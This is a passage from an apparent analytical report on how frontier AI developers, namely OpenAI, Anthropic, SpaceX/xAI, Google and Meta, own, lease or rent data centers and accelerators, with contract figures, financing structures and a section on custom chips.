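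### Ohio: a lease with Nvidia's support

OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for the Ohio campus, which will occupy the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. It will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available, and construction will continue until 2032. The 8 gigawatts are IT power. The larger number in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026) refers to the new energy infrastructure that will support the site, which will total at least 10 gigawatts.

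OpenAI once again needed help from a company with better credit. Nvidia will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guarantee part of the lease and power payments for roughly the first 4 gigawatts. Under this kind of guarantee, called a backstop, a stronger company covers payments that a tenant fails to make. Nvidia also made a commitment about the site's residual value, meaning what it will be worth later. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* explains that many frontier labs are growing faster than their "balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support." This on-the-record explanation closely matches The Information's account of why OpenAI struggled to borrow in 2025.

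In return, the site will hold only Nvidia's chips, so OpenAI can't install its own accelerators there. OpenAI has thus accepted an exclusive arrangement with a chip maker at this campus, after leaving one with a cloud company. Nvidia expects each generation of its hardware at the site to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion.

OpenAI and Nvidia describe OpenAI's role differently. OpenAI says SB Energy will "build, own, and operate the data center" and that OpenAI will be the customer. Nvidia says OpenAI will "build and operate" an AI factory there, Nvidia's term for a data center full of AI hardware. Both could be true if SB Energy runs the building and OpenAI runs the accelerators. OpenAI would then be the operator under a direct lease, which would change its position more than any of its cloud contracts did. But neither announcement identifies the owner of the chips, and Nvidia's wording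 alone is weak evidence that OpenAI will run them.

### Georgia: land, power and an unfinished plan

OpenAI's clearest step toward ownership is Project Camellia, a campus in Effingham County, Georgia, that it announced in July 2026. It is the first site where OpenAI is the lead designer and developer. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) says the company is contracting with the utility Georgia Power for 3.2 gigawatts, to be delivered in phases between 2028 and 2032. OpenAI has also paid what Sachin Katti, its vice president of compute strategy, called a "meaningful amount" to reserve the electricity. Other companies arrange the power at the Abilene and Ohio sites.

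OpenAI had already acquired the land by then, Katti said. Infobae's *Vecinos de Georgia demandaron a OpenAI por ocultar un centro de datos* (2026) reports that three residents allege in a lawsuit that the seller transferred 1,440 acres on July 24 to Octans GA, a company through which OpenAI is acting. They also allege that Octans signed purchase agreements in May and July, before the county's development authority formally considered the project, according to IBTimes UK's *Residents Say OpenAI's $20B Data Centre Was Planned in Secret Meetings*. Courts have not ruled on the residents' allegations, which include fraud and conspiracy.

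In another lawsuit, a group called One Hundred Miles and five neighbors accuse local officials of breaking Georgia's open-meetings and public-records laws. In October they asked a judge to void the sale agreements without waiting for a trial. Meanwhile, county commissioners approved a preliminary site plan in November, the second of three reviews, and workers are preparing the site, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* (2026).

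OpenAI's announced investment in its planned 3.2-gigawatt Georgia campus probably covers the land, buildings and power connections but not the chips, which suggests that OpenAI has not yet arranged to own them. BTW Media's *OpenAI plans 3.2GW Georgia data centre campus* reports that the county values the project at $20 billion or more and that OpenAI expects to spend over $30 billion if it builds the full campus. At the estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt used in Jacobs's *Unlimited power*, a fully equipped campus would cost $160 billion. Cleanview's typical cost for an empty building with power gives $29 billion to $35 billion, close to OpenAI's figure. OpenAI could buy the chips itself, lease them, or let a cloud company install its own.

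It is also unclear who will run the campus. In July, OpenAI said it still had significant work to do on design, financing and the operating model, and Katti said it was choosing a partner to build and operate the site. If the partner is a cloud company that runs the machines, OpenAI would own the land but still be a cloud customer.

### Which campuses does OpenAI "own and operate"?

In November 2026, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity its projects use, publish their water and power consumption, and stop relying on nondisclosure agreements. It said these commitments applied at "the campuses we own and operate" (quoted in Shapero, *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework*). The wording suggests that OpenAI already has several such campuses.

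None of the leased campuses fits the description. Oracle runs the cloud at Abilene, and SB Energy is to own and operate the sites in Milam County and Ohio. Georgia is the only candidate left among OpenAI's known large sites. In its coverage of the November pledges, the Russian-language article *OpenAI оплатит электричество своих дата-центров* (2026) mentions OpenAI's agreement with Georgia Power, which lets the utility reduce power to the site when demand is high.

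The phrase most likely refers to Project Camellia and to campuses that OpenAI hopes to build later. OpenAI may have decided since July to operate the Georgia site itself, or it may have used "operate" loosely. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Georgia county leaders hit with Mafia-style RICO racketeering lawsuit* describes Octans as the entity operating the data center for OpenAI, but the data center does not exist yet.

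Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, which would have to describe its property and major commitments, outsiders have to work out its holdings from announcements, press reports and court papers. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration document for an American share offering, but no public version appears to have followed by November. That month, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it would be ready to go public in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

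### More landlords, and one campus of its own

The changes to the Microsoft contract gave OpenAI a choice of suppliers but no assets, and so far it has used that choice mainly to add landlords and cloud companies. The exception is Georgia, which accounts for 3.2 gigawatts, or 15%, of the roughly 21 gigawatts in OpenAI's contracts that state a size in gigawatts. The rest is 6 from Oracle, 2 from Amazon, 0.75 from Cerebras, 1 in Milam County and 8 in Ohio. Georgia's real share is probably lower, because the total leaves out Azure, Google and CoreWeave, and because the Georgia figure appears to be the utility's full supply while the Ohio figure counts only IT power.

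OpenAI seems serious about gaining more control over its compute. It has hired Brent Mayo, who helped build xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, to lead data center construction and delivery. Mayo will work on the Georgia campus, but Mint reports that his main job is to make sure OpenAI's cloud partners finish their data centers on time.

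## Is Anthropic becoming an operator of its own data centers?

Anthropic has begun leasing chips and data centers outside the big cloud providers, and the first of these sites opened in 2026. However, Anthropic may not operate them itself. The registration statement for its planned share offering, public since October 2026, describes sites that other companies run on its behalf.

### The rented base

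At the end of 2025, cloud companies owned virtually all of Anthropic's compute, roughly 1.4 gigawatts. The largest part came from Project Rainier, Amazon's program to supply Anthropic with data centers full of Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that the program's Indiana campus had more than 600 megawatts of IT power. The campus held roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips, about half of all those Amazon had deployed by early 2026. Another Amazon campus, in Mississippi, held the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably its only user. The two campuses may have supplied about half of Anthropic's compute.

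Anthropic enlarged this base in April 2026, when it promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. In return, Amazon will provide up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to the investment firm InterCapital. The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* notes that Amazon was still Anthropic's most important cloud partner that month. Anthropic also rents from Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda.

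### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before the April deal. It then agreed to invest up to $25 billion more, with $5 billion provided immediately and the rest dependent on milestones. Google plans to invest up to $40 billion, according to Florida Statesman's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. Google and the chip maker AMD have each tied part of their funding to Anthropic's lease obligations or to equipment entering service, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Some of the money these companies invest will therefore return to them as payment for compute.

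These stakes don't make Amazon or Google Anthropic's parent company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that the holders of Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares are "primarily strategic business partners," including Google and Amazon. So Google's TPUs count as rented compute when Anthropic uses them, even though they count as owned when Google DeepMind does.

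Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google for sales as well as compute. Their clouds handled 47% of its sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Both companies also develop competing models. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from what it buys. Anthropic hopes to reduce this dependence through Anthropic Direct, a program under which it leases chips itself and places them in dedicated data centers.

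### From the Fluidstack plan to signed leases

The program grew out of the $50 billion plan that Anthropic announced with Fluidstack in November 2025. The plan covered sites in Texas and New York that would open during 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Fluidstack, a neocloud, was one of the first outside companies to receive Google's TPUs.

By February 2026, Anthropic was discussing a goal of at least 10 gigawatts of capacity over several years, about seven times what it had at the end of 2025. It had also hired people to pursue that goal. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans* names Tim Hughes, from the data center company Stack Infrastructure, and Brett Rogers, who had spent six years building data centers at Google.

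In June, The Information reported that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases in the United States, totaling more than 1 gigawatt. In September, it reported early talks for Anthropic to lease up to another gigawatt directly from the developer majority-owned by Apollo. It is not clear whether those talks led to a lease.

Anthropic is developing about a dozen large sites in North America, according to newmoney's *Anthropic*, a Greek account of a Financial Times report. One is River Bend in Louisiana, where about 1,300 people are working around the clock on a 245-megawatt data center. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists another at a Kentucky campus belonging to TeraWulf, which has a background in bitcoin mining. TeraWulf's July filing records a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts there, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. The Theseus venture will own more sites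 and lease them to Anthropic.

Hut 8 is building the River Bend campus, and Fluidstack, not Anthropic, is the direct tenant. Fluidstack leases the campus on Anthropic's behalf, with a guarantee from Google, and will start paying rent when Hut 8 delivers the first data hall, planned for spring 2027. Anthropic itself will lease the chips at River Bend, whereas at Hut 8's Texas site it is a cloud customer of Lambda.

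Anthropic has also taken on part of the work of securing electricity. In late September it reached a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, according to a Financial Times report described in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Reuters could not independently verify the report. Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, calls the deal the largest acquisition of power-generation equipment by an AI company. If Anthropic keeps the generators, it will own part of the power supply at sites where it owns neither the building nor the chips.

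### Does Anthropic rent, lease or buy its TPUs?

Anthropic mostly rents and leases its data centers, on terms that vary by agreement. In October 2025, it secured access to up to one million TPUs, totaling more than a gigawatt of capacity. Cape Fear Advisors describes this as a Google Cloud deal whose value appears only within Google's total backlog of cloud orders. That would make it a rental. But the description may be incomplete, because Anthropic had also ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs from Broadcom by early 2026, and it is unclear whether those chips count toward the million.

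Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had signed an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity," starting in 2027. Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether it would rent, lease or buy the chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company's registration statement lists at least $114.5 billion owed to Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and about $161.2 billion in rent for TPU equipment under five-year leases with Broadcom.

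The Google contract is for infrastructure services, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which carries a Reuters account of an earlier draft. Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum, as is ordinary in large cloud contracts.

The Broadcom leases are closer to ownership. The first batch contains about 875,000 TPUs, which draw nearly 1 gigawatt and will go into four data centers, including River Bend. A separate equipment company, financed with a loan of about $35 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Epoch AI explains that this financing starts with Anthropic's promise to pay rent. The rent is about $7.2 billion a year, and Anthropic can buy the chips at the end of the lease for $95, according to newmoney. Even if that price is per chip, the whole batch would cost about $83 million, compared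 with $36 billion in rent over five years.

With a final price that low, the lease works much like buying the chips in installments. Investors hold title for five years, but Anthropic pays for the chips and can keep their remaining value afterward. Under Epoch AI's test of control, the chips could reasonably count as Anthropic's, which would raise the share of frontier compute that developers own. If the chips are TPUv7s, the batch provides about 2 million H100e, more than Anthropic's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

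Anthropic has agreed to lease about 3.5 gigawatts more from Broadcom. Press reports give two totals for its TPU rent, $161.2 billion and $125.2 billion. The difference is exactly the $36 billion due on the first batch, so the smaller figure probably covers only the additional 3.5 gigawatts. Investors will own at least some of these chips too. UA.News reports a $63 billion deal that set up another company to buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. At the first batch's cost per gigawatt, $63 billion would pay for a little under 2 gigawatts.

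| TPU agreement | Size | Cost to Anthropic | Form | Title to the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Up to 1 million chips; over 1 GW | Unclear | Apparently a Google Cloud rental | Google, for the rented chips |
| Google contract from April 2026 | Unclear; may overlap with the October deal | At least $114.5 billion | Cloud services | Google |
| First Broadcom batch | About 875,000 chips; nearly 1 GW | About $36 billion over five years | Equipment lease | Separate equipment company |
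| Further Broadcom leases | About 3.5 GW | Probably $125.2 billion over five years | Equipment lease | Separate companies, at least in part |
| Google and other TPU providers, 2028–2031 | Unclear | $125 billion to $150 billion, estimated | Unclear | Unclear |

The leases also look cheap next to Anthropic's most expensive cloud capacity. They cost about $7 billion per gigawatt each year, while the investment bank Evercore ISI estimates that Anthropic pays SpaceX about $30 billion per gigawatt under their first contract. SpaceX's price includes the building and electricity, so the real saving is smaller than the difference between these figures, but the gap is large enough to explain why Anthropic wants fewer intermediaries.

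### Who would run the machines?

Under a direct lease, Anthropic would run the machines and the landlord would look after the building. Anthropic already does some of this work on rented capacity. Forlini reports that the company has spent years building software that assigns its workloads to different kinds of chips across several clouds.

According to the press account in June, the company planned to lease and operate its own data centers. Anthropic's registration statement describes a smaller role, in which partners will find the land, arrange the power and manage the data centers. In Global Data Center Hub's summary of the filing, other companies operate the facilities on Anthropic's behalf, and the filing names a Fluidstack company as a provider of development and operations services.

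Operations services could mean only looking after the building, or could also include installing servers, replacing failed chips and managing the network and basic software. Fluidstack could do either, since it already runs a cloud business. The narrower meaning seems more likely, because Anthropic leases the chips itself, which leaves Fluidstack with no computing capacity of its own to sell at these sites. Anthropic would then control the computing day to day, making it the operator in the sense that matters for regulation, even if it employs nobody to maintain the cooling system.

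Several details that would settle the question are not public:

- whether Fluidstack's staff have administrator access to the machines;
- whether anyone outside Anthropic keeps records of how it uses them;
- whether Fluidstack, the landlord or the chip lessor can disconnect the machines if Anthropic misses a payment.

Anthropic has taken on more of the risk. A cloud company normally has to make sure the building, chips and electricity are ready at the same time, and its customer pays when the service begins. Anthropic now has separate contracts for each, and it warns investors that payments may fall due before a site can generate revenue. Some of its power and data center contracts require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use and to cover fuel costs without a cap. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one colocation provider's power contract.

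Anthropic's stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments," which lets it choose from the accelerators available when a building is ready.

### Is direct capacity growing faster than cloud capacity?

Anthropic's lease commitments are growing faster than its purchase commitments. In the first half of 2026, its signed leases that had not yet started grew 6.4-fold, from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. Its minimum purchase commitments, which include its cloud contracts, grew 4.9-fold, from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion. The comparison is imperfect because accounting rules can treat a dedicated cluster in someone else's cloud as a lease. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the same six months.

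By November, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Only $70.7 billion is due in the year ending September 2027. About half of the total is due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

The announced cloud deals still cover more gigawatts than the direct ones. Amazon's deal covers up to 5 gigawatts and Google's October 2025 deal more than 1, for a total of at least 6 without Anthropic's other cloud suppliers. The Broadcom leases cover about 4.5 gigawatts. AMD could supply up to 2 gigawatts more from 2027, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions*. The AMD deal may count as direct, since the contract is for hardware, but it is unclear where the chips will go.

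However, much of the announced cloud capacity may not be firmly committed. Amazon's minimum of $110 billion over ten years averages $11 billion a year. That would cover about 1.5 gigawatts of chips at the rate Anthropic pays to lease TPUs, even if the buildings and electricity were free. Google's minimum averages about $16 billion a year, enough for about 2.2 gigawatts on the same terms. Unless cloud capacity is much cheaper than leased TPUs, these two minimums pay for less than 4 gigawatts. Contracts with Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda add about $19 billion a year if each runs for seven years, which would buy about 0.6 gigawatts at SpaceX's price. On this rough estimate, Anthropic's firm cloud commitments are about the same size as its 4.5 gigawatts of TPU leases.

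The buildings for those TPUs are harder to identify. River Bend and the Kentucky campus together provide about 650 megawatts, a seventh of what the leased chips need. The other sites, including those in the original Fluidstack plan, would have to supply the rest.

Cloud companies probably supplied most of the capacity that Anthropic added in 2026. Parekh (2026, *AI*), citing The Information, puts the company's total at 5 gigawatts for 2026, 9.5 for 2027 and more than 15 for 2028. Most of the leased TPUs don't arrive until 2027 or later. If all 4.5 gigawatts of them are running by the end of 2028, they will make up at most 30% of Anthropic's compute, compared with almost none at the end of 2025.

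## Do developers that own their compute stay self-sufficient?

SpaceX, Google and Meta all own large fleets of accelerators, but each has rented compute from other companies. SpaceX and Google also rent capacity to rivals. In 2026 Google, which owns more AI compute than anyone else, became a customer of SpaceX.

### Colossus before the tenants

xAI began building its own data centers after its cloud talks with Oracle failed. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, claims in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that xAI brought the first cluster of Colossus 1 online in 122 days, using the shell of an existing factory in Memphis. The first cluster of Colossus 2 took 91 days. For comparison, the company gives about two years as the usual time for a new 100-megawatt data center. These are SpaceX's own figures, from a document written to sell shares.

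Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 to September 2024 and estimates that another 100,000 were running by February 2025. Colossus 2 had about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs by October 2025 and had added a second group of the same size by April 2026.

SpaceX told investors that owning this hardware "eliminates external bottlenecks" and lets it train models faster and at lower cost. It still depended on Nvidia for the chips, and xAI never stopped renting altogether. According to Epoch AI, xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle in 2024. Such cloud contracts often last several years, so xAI may have kept the cluster into 2026.

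The rented part was small, however. At $2 per GPU-hour, 20,000 H100s cost about $350 million a year. SpaceX reported $1.18 billion of AI research and development spending for 2024, which also covered salaries, data and the early running costs of Colossus 1, so the cloud bill is unlikely to have been much larger. Until the spring of 2026, then, xAI came fairly close to supplying its own compute.

### Anthropic moves in

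In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors and 300 megawatts of capacity, according to The Free Press Journal (2026). Under the original terms, which Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's registration statement, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while capacity ramped up. Either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

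Anthropic has since committed to much more. Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026) reports that its payments could total $120.5 billion through 2029, reaching about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. Anthropic can still leave with 90 days' notice, but only after non-cancellable periods that apparently end in January and March 2027.

SpaceX still operates Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 and says it owns them, although outside investors may hold title to some of the chips. Its contracts with Anthropic are "Cloud Services Agreements" that provide access to compute capacity, so Anthropic is a cloud customer, as it is at Amazon. Anthropic has a dedicated cluster at Colossus 1 but shares the Colossus 2 campus with SpaceX's own lab, which was training Grok 5 there when SpaceX disclosed the deal.

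Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote in May that the company would use the Colossus capacity for inference, meaning running finished models for customers, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). xAI had trained models on the same GPUs, so Anthropic could presumably switch to training.

### Google becomes a tenant

A few weeks later, Google signed a similar contract to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and supporting hardware. Google called this "bridge capacity" to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses, according to The Next Web (2026).

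The contract put most of the delivery risk on SpaceX. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google could end it if SpaceX failed to provide the chips by September 30. A summary by Particle News (2026), which is weaker evidence, adds that SpaceX had a one-month grace period, after which Google could end the contract or accept fewer GPUs for a proportionally lower fee. After December 31, either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

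The deal seems to have continued past the deadline. In late October, Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) listed Google, Anthropic and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, among the customers whose compute contracts bring SpaceX revenue.

| Customer | Capacity | Monthly fee | Runs until | Right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, original terms | All of Colossus 1, part of Colossus 2 | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | Either side, 90 days' notice |
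| Anthropic, expanded terms | Unclear | About $3.1 billion from December 2026 | 2029 | Anthropic, 90 days' notice after non-cancellable periods |
| Google | About 110,000 GPUs | $920 million | June 2029 | Either side, 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026 |
| Reflection AI | Unclear | $150 million | Unclear | Unclear |

### How firm are these contracts?

The widely reported totals assume that no customer ends its contract early. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that Google would pay $30.4 billion over 33 months, but point out that the contract requires less. If Google gave notice at the start of January 2027, it would pay for about six months in all, or roughly $5.5 billion.

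SpaceX's accounts support this. The cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter included $14.1 billion in contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The original Anthropic contract and the Google contract had a combined advertised value of more than $70 billion. SpaceX probably counted only the payments that its customers couldn't cancel.

Google pays a high price for this flexibility. Its fee is about $8,400 per GPU each month, or $11.50 an hour. Three-year rentals of comparable Blackwell chips cost $3.30 to $3.96 an hour in August 2025, according to industry surveys cited by Epoch AI. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices had risen by about 30% that year, but Google is paying more than twice the surveyed rate even after adjusting for that increase. Part of the premium may be for getting a large number of working chips at short notice. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic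 is also paying a large premium in its deal.

At these prices, renting out compute has quickly become SpaceX's main AI business. Its AI revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.6 billion in the third, more than its Starlink satellite service brought in. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the growth to computing leases, Grok and the acquisition of Cursor, a maker of coding tools. The leases probably contributed the most. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's total revenue that quarter, according to Business Today. That is about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the AI unit's revenue.

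### Does SpaceX still have enough for its own models?

SpaceX has been adding computing capacity while renting it out. According to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*, its capacity grew from about 1 gigawatt in March 2026 to 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, and it spent $19.6 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, largely for computing.

Epoch AI estimates that the two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. Renting out Colossus 1 left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million, before subtracting Anthropic's part of Colossus 2. The GPUs allocated to Google reduce that by about another 280,000 from October. But Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would bring the two sites to nearly 2.1 million.

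The disclosed fees allow a rough estimate of how much of that capacity will go to tenants. If Anthropic pays the same price per H100e as Google, its original $1.25 billion a month would rent about 380,000 H100e. That is plausible for a deal covering all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000, and part of Colossus 2. At the same price, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 940,000. Adding Google and Reflection AI brings the total for tenants to nearly 1.3 million, or about 60% of the two sites' capacity.

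SpaceXAI would then have about 800,000 H100e at Colossus for its own use, less than it had in mid-2026 but more than the roughly 620,000 it used in total at the end of 2025. If Anthropic pays less per unit than Google, or if construction falls behind, SpaceXAI's share will be smaller. Either way, most of the compute at the best-known self-built AI data center would serve other companies.

### Why would Google need to rent?

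SpaceX became a cloud company within a few months, whereas Google has long rented TPUs and Nvidia GPUs to outside customers, including other frontier developers. Epoch AI reports that in February 2026 Google expected "just over half" of its machine-learning compute to serve Google Cloud that year, a similar share to 2025. It isn't clear whether Google measures this split in power, spending or computing speed.

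The Cloud half doesn't all go to outsiders, because it includes business customers' use of Gemini. Epoch AI's estimates leave about 65% of that half for renting out chips and for serving other companies' models. They imply the following approximate split of the 3.4 million H100e that Google had running at the end of 2025:

- 1.6 million H100e, or 46%, for DeepMind, including Gemini's business customers;
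- 1.1 million, or about a third, for outside customers of Google Cloud;
- 0.7 million, or about a fifth, for search, advertising and Google's other products.

The split depends heavily on Epoch AI's guesses about DeepMind, and it is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' estimate that DeepMind's training alone uses 40% of Google's compute. That training isn't part of the half assigned to Cloud, so only about 10% of the total would remain for running Gemini for consumers and for everything else Google does. Epoch AI notes this conflict but can't resolve it. Either SemiAnalysis' figure is too high or the two companies are measuring different things.

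According to Epoch AI's figures, Google was renting out almost four times as much compute at the end of 2025 as it later agreed to rent from SpaceX. In principle, it could have avoided the SpaceX deal by taking back some of that compute from its cloud customers, but it has presumably promised them much of it under contract, and they bring in revenue. Some of the chips Google owned were also not running yet.

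The SpaceX rental of 280,000 H100e equals about 8% of the compute Google had running in its own fleet at the end of 2025, and a smaller percentage of what it has now. The rented compute is for serving customers, so it doesn't suggest that Google has stopped training its largest models on its own TPUs. But Google will spend $11 billion a year on a competitor's hardware if the contract continues. A company can own millions of accelerators and still not have enough installed and uncommitted when demand jumps.

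### Meta's cloud contracts

Meta has no large cloud business, but Meta Superintelligence Labs still has to compete for chips with the company's advertising business. Meta's recommender systems support more than $200 billion a year in advertising revenue, so moving chips from them to the lab would be expensive.

That may be one reason Meta began renting on a large scale in 2025. Epoch AI lists four large cloud deals reported that year. Meta has also built very large clusters of its own, including one with 100,000 H100s that it completed in late 2024 and said would train frontier models.

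| Cloud company | Reported value | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $20 billion, not officially confirmed | Unclear | $3.3 billion if six years |
| CoreWeave | $14.2 billion | Through 2031 | $2.3 billion |
| Google | $10 billion | Six years | $1.6 billion |
| Nebius | $3 billion | Five years | $0.6 billion |

These deals total about $47 billion, or nearly $8 billion a year. Meta separately disclosed that it signed $40 billion of cloud contracts in October 2025. Some of that probably overlaps with the reported deals, but it is unclear how much, so Meta may be renting more than the table shows. It signed another deal with CoreWeave in April 2026.

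Very little of this capacity was running at first. CoreWeave's chief executive said the $14.2 billion contract would come online in 2026. In the first quarter, two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's $2 billion revenue, and no other customer provided more than 10%. Meta therefore paid CoreWeave at most $200 million that quarter, or $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's average annual value. Epoch AI estimates a one-in-four chance that Meta had no rented capacity running under any of the deals at the end of 2025.

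Once the contracts are fully running, Meta's lab could be renting a large share of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that Meta pays about $1.34 per H100e-hour. At that price, $7.8 billion a year would rent about 660,000 H100e. The lab had about 890,000 H100e of Meta-owned hardware at the end of 2025. If all the rented capacity went to the lab and its owned hardware stayed the same, the lab would rent about 43% of its compute. The actual share will probably be lower, because Meta is still buying chips.

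Meta may also start selling some of its own capacity through the cloud in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which names no customer, price or site. Meta would then be both renting and selling compute, as Google does. A company might do both because its spare capacity is in the wrong place, uses the wrong chips for its own models, or becomes available only after it has signed a contract for more.

### Chinese developers

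An international licence would also have to cover developers such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, but Epoch AI's datasets don't show how much compute each of them uses or owns. Epoch AI estimates that China has about 10% of the world's AI compute, based on where the chips went. If a Chinese developer rents a cluster in another country, those chips belong to a foreign cloud company and don't add to China's share, so the 10% figure could understate what Chinese developers can use. It also doesn't show whether they have the same mix of roles as their American rivals. Alibaba, at least, both develops models and runs a cloud business, as Google does, so it can supply its own compute and rent to other developers.

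### Owner, tenant and supplier at once

Among the American companies, each large owner now has at least two of these roles.

| Company | Builds models on its own machines | Rents from | Rents out to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Grok 5 at Colossus 2 | Oracle in 2024, possibly later | Anthropic, Google, Reflection AI |
| Google | Gemini on TPUs | SpaceX | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and others |
| Meta | Frontier models on its own clusters | CoreWeave, Google, Oracle, Nebius | Possibly outside customers from 2026 |

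Whether a developer is an owner-operator therefore depends on the training run. SpaceX is one when it trains Grok 5 at Colossus 2, but it is also Anthropic's cloud provider on the same campus. These roles can change quickly. Until May 2026, a developer ran its own hardware at Colossus 1 with no outside operator. The site then became a cloud data center with a single customer, using the same chips and building. If Anthropic gives notice in 2027, SpaceX could be training its own models there again three months later. A regulator that wanted to know who was checking whom would therefore have to track the contracts for each site as well as who owns it.

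## What do custom chips change?

Custom accelerators have cut costs for the companies that design them and given developers an alternative to Nvidia. They have done much less to make developers self-sufficient. Developers often use custom chips that they neither designed nor own. Broadcom helps design several of these chips, and one Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips.

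### How a custom accelerator is made

GPUs began as graphics chips and can handle many kinds of parallel calculation. Neural networks mostly need one kind, multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices. A custom accelerator devotes more of its area to that operation. Google's TPUv7, also called Ironwood, multiplies matrices in units built around a 256-by-256 grid of arithmetic circuits, according to SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7 Ironwood*. Numbers pass directly from one circuit to the next, so the chip fetches them from memory less often.

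The hardware difference between custom chips and GPUs is smaller than it sounds. Nvidia's GPUs also have special circuits for matrices, and OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, called his company's custom chip "a very general purpose device," according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat*. Software is a bigger obstacle to using custom chips. Most AI developers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a company with a new chip has to offer them another way to run their programs. Amazon has released a tool that lets programs written in PyTorch, the most common AI framework, run on Trainium without being rewritten, according to Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Google has published a similar tool for TPUs.

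Several companies share the work of making a chip. For OpenAI's first accelerator, Jalapeño, OpenAI provided the requirements and architectural ideas, and Broadcom contributed semiconductor design and networking. TSMC manufactures the chip, and Celestica helps build the servers, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI reveals its first in-house AI inference chip ‘Jalapeño’ developed with Broadcom* (2026). Google does most of the TPU's design, and Broadcom helps in the later stages.

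Other manufacturers supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Samsung and SK Hynix have provided it for TPUs, according to SemiAnalysis.

### Five chip programs

Google began developing TPUs in 2013, years before its rivals started their own programs. The current, eighth generation has separate versions for training (8t) and inference (8i). The Decoder reports that Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, which shows that they can be used to train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs amounted to almost 4 million H100e at the end of 2025 (range 3.1 to 4.5 million).

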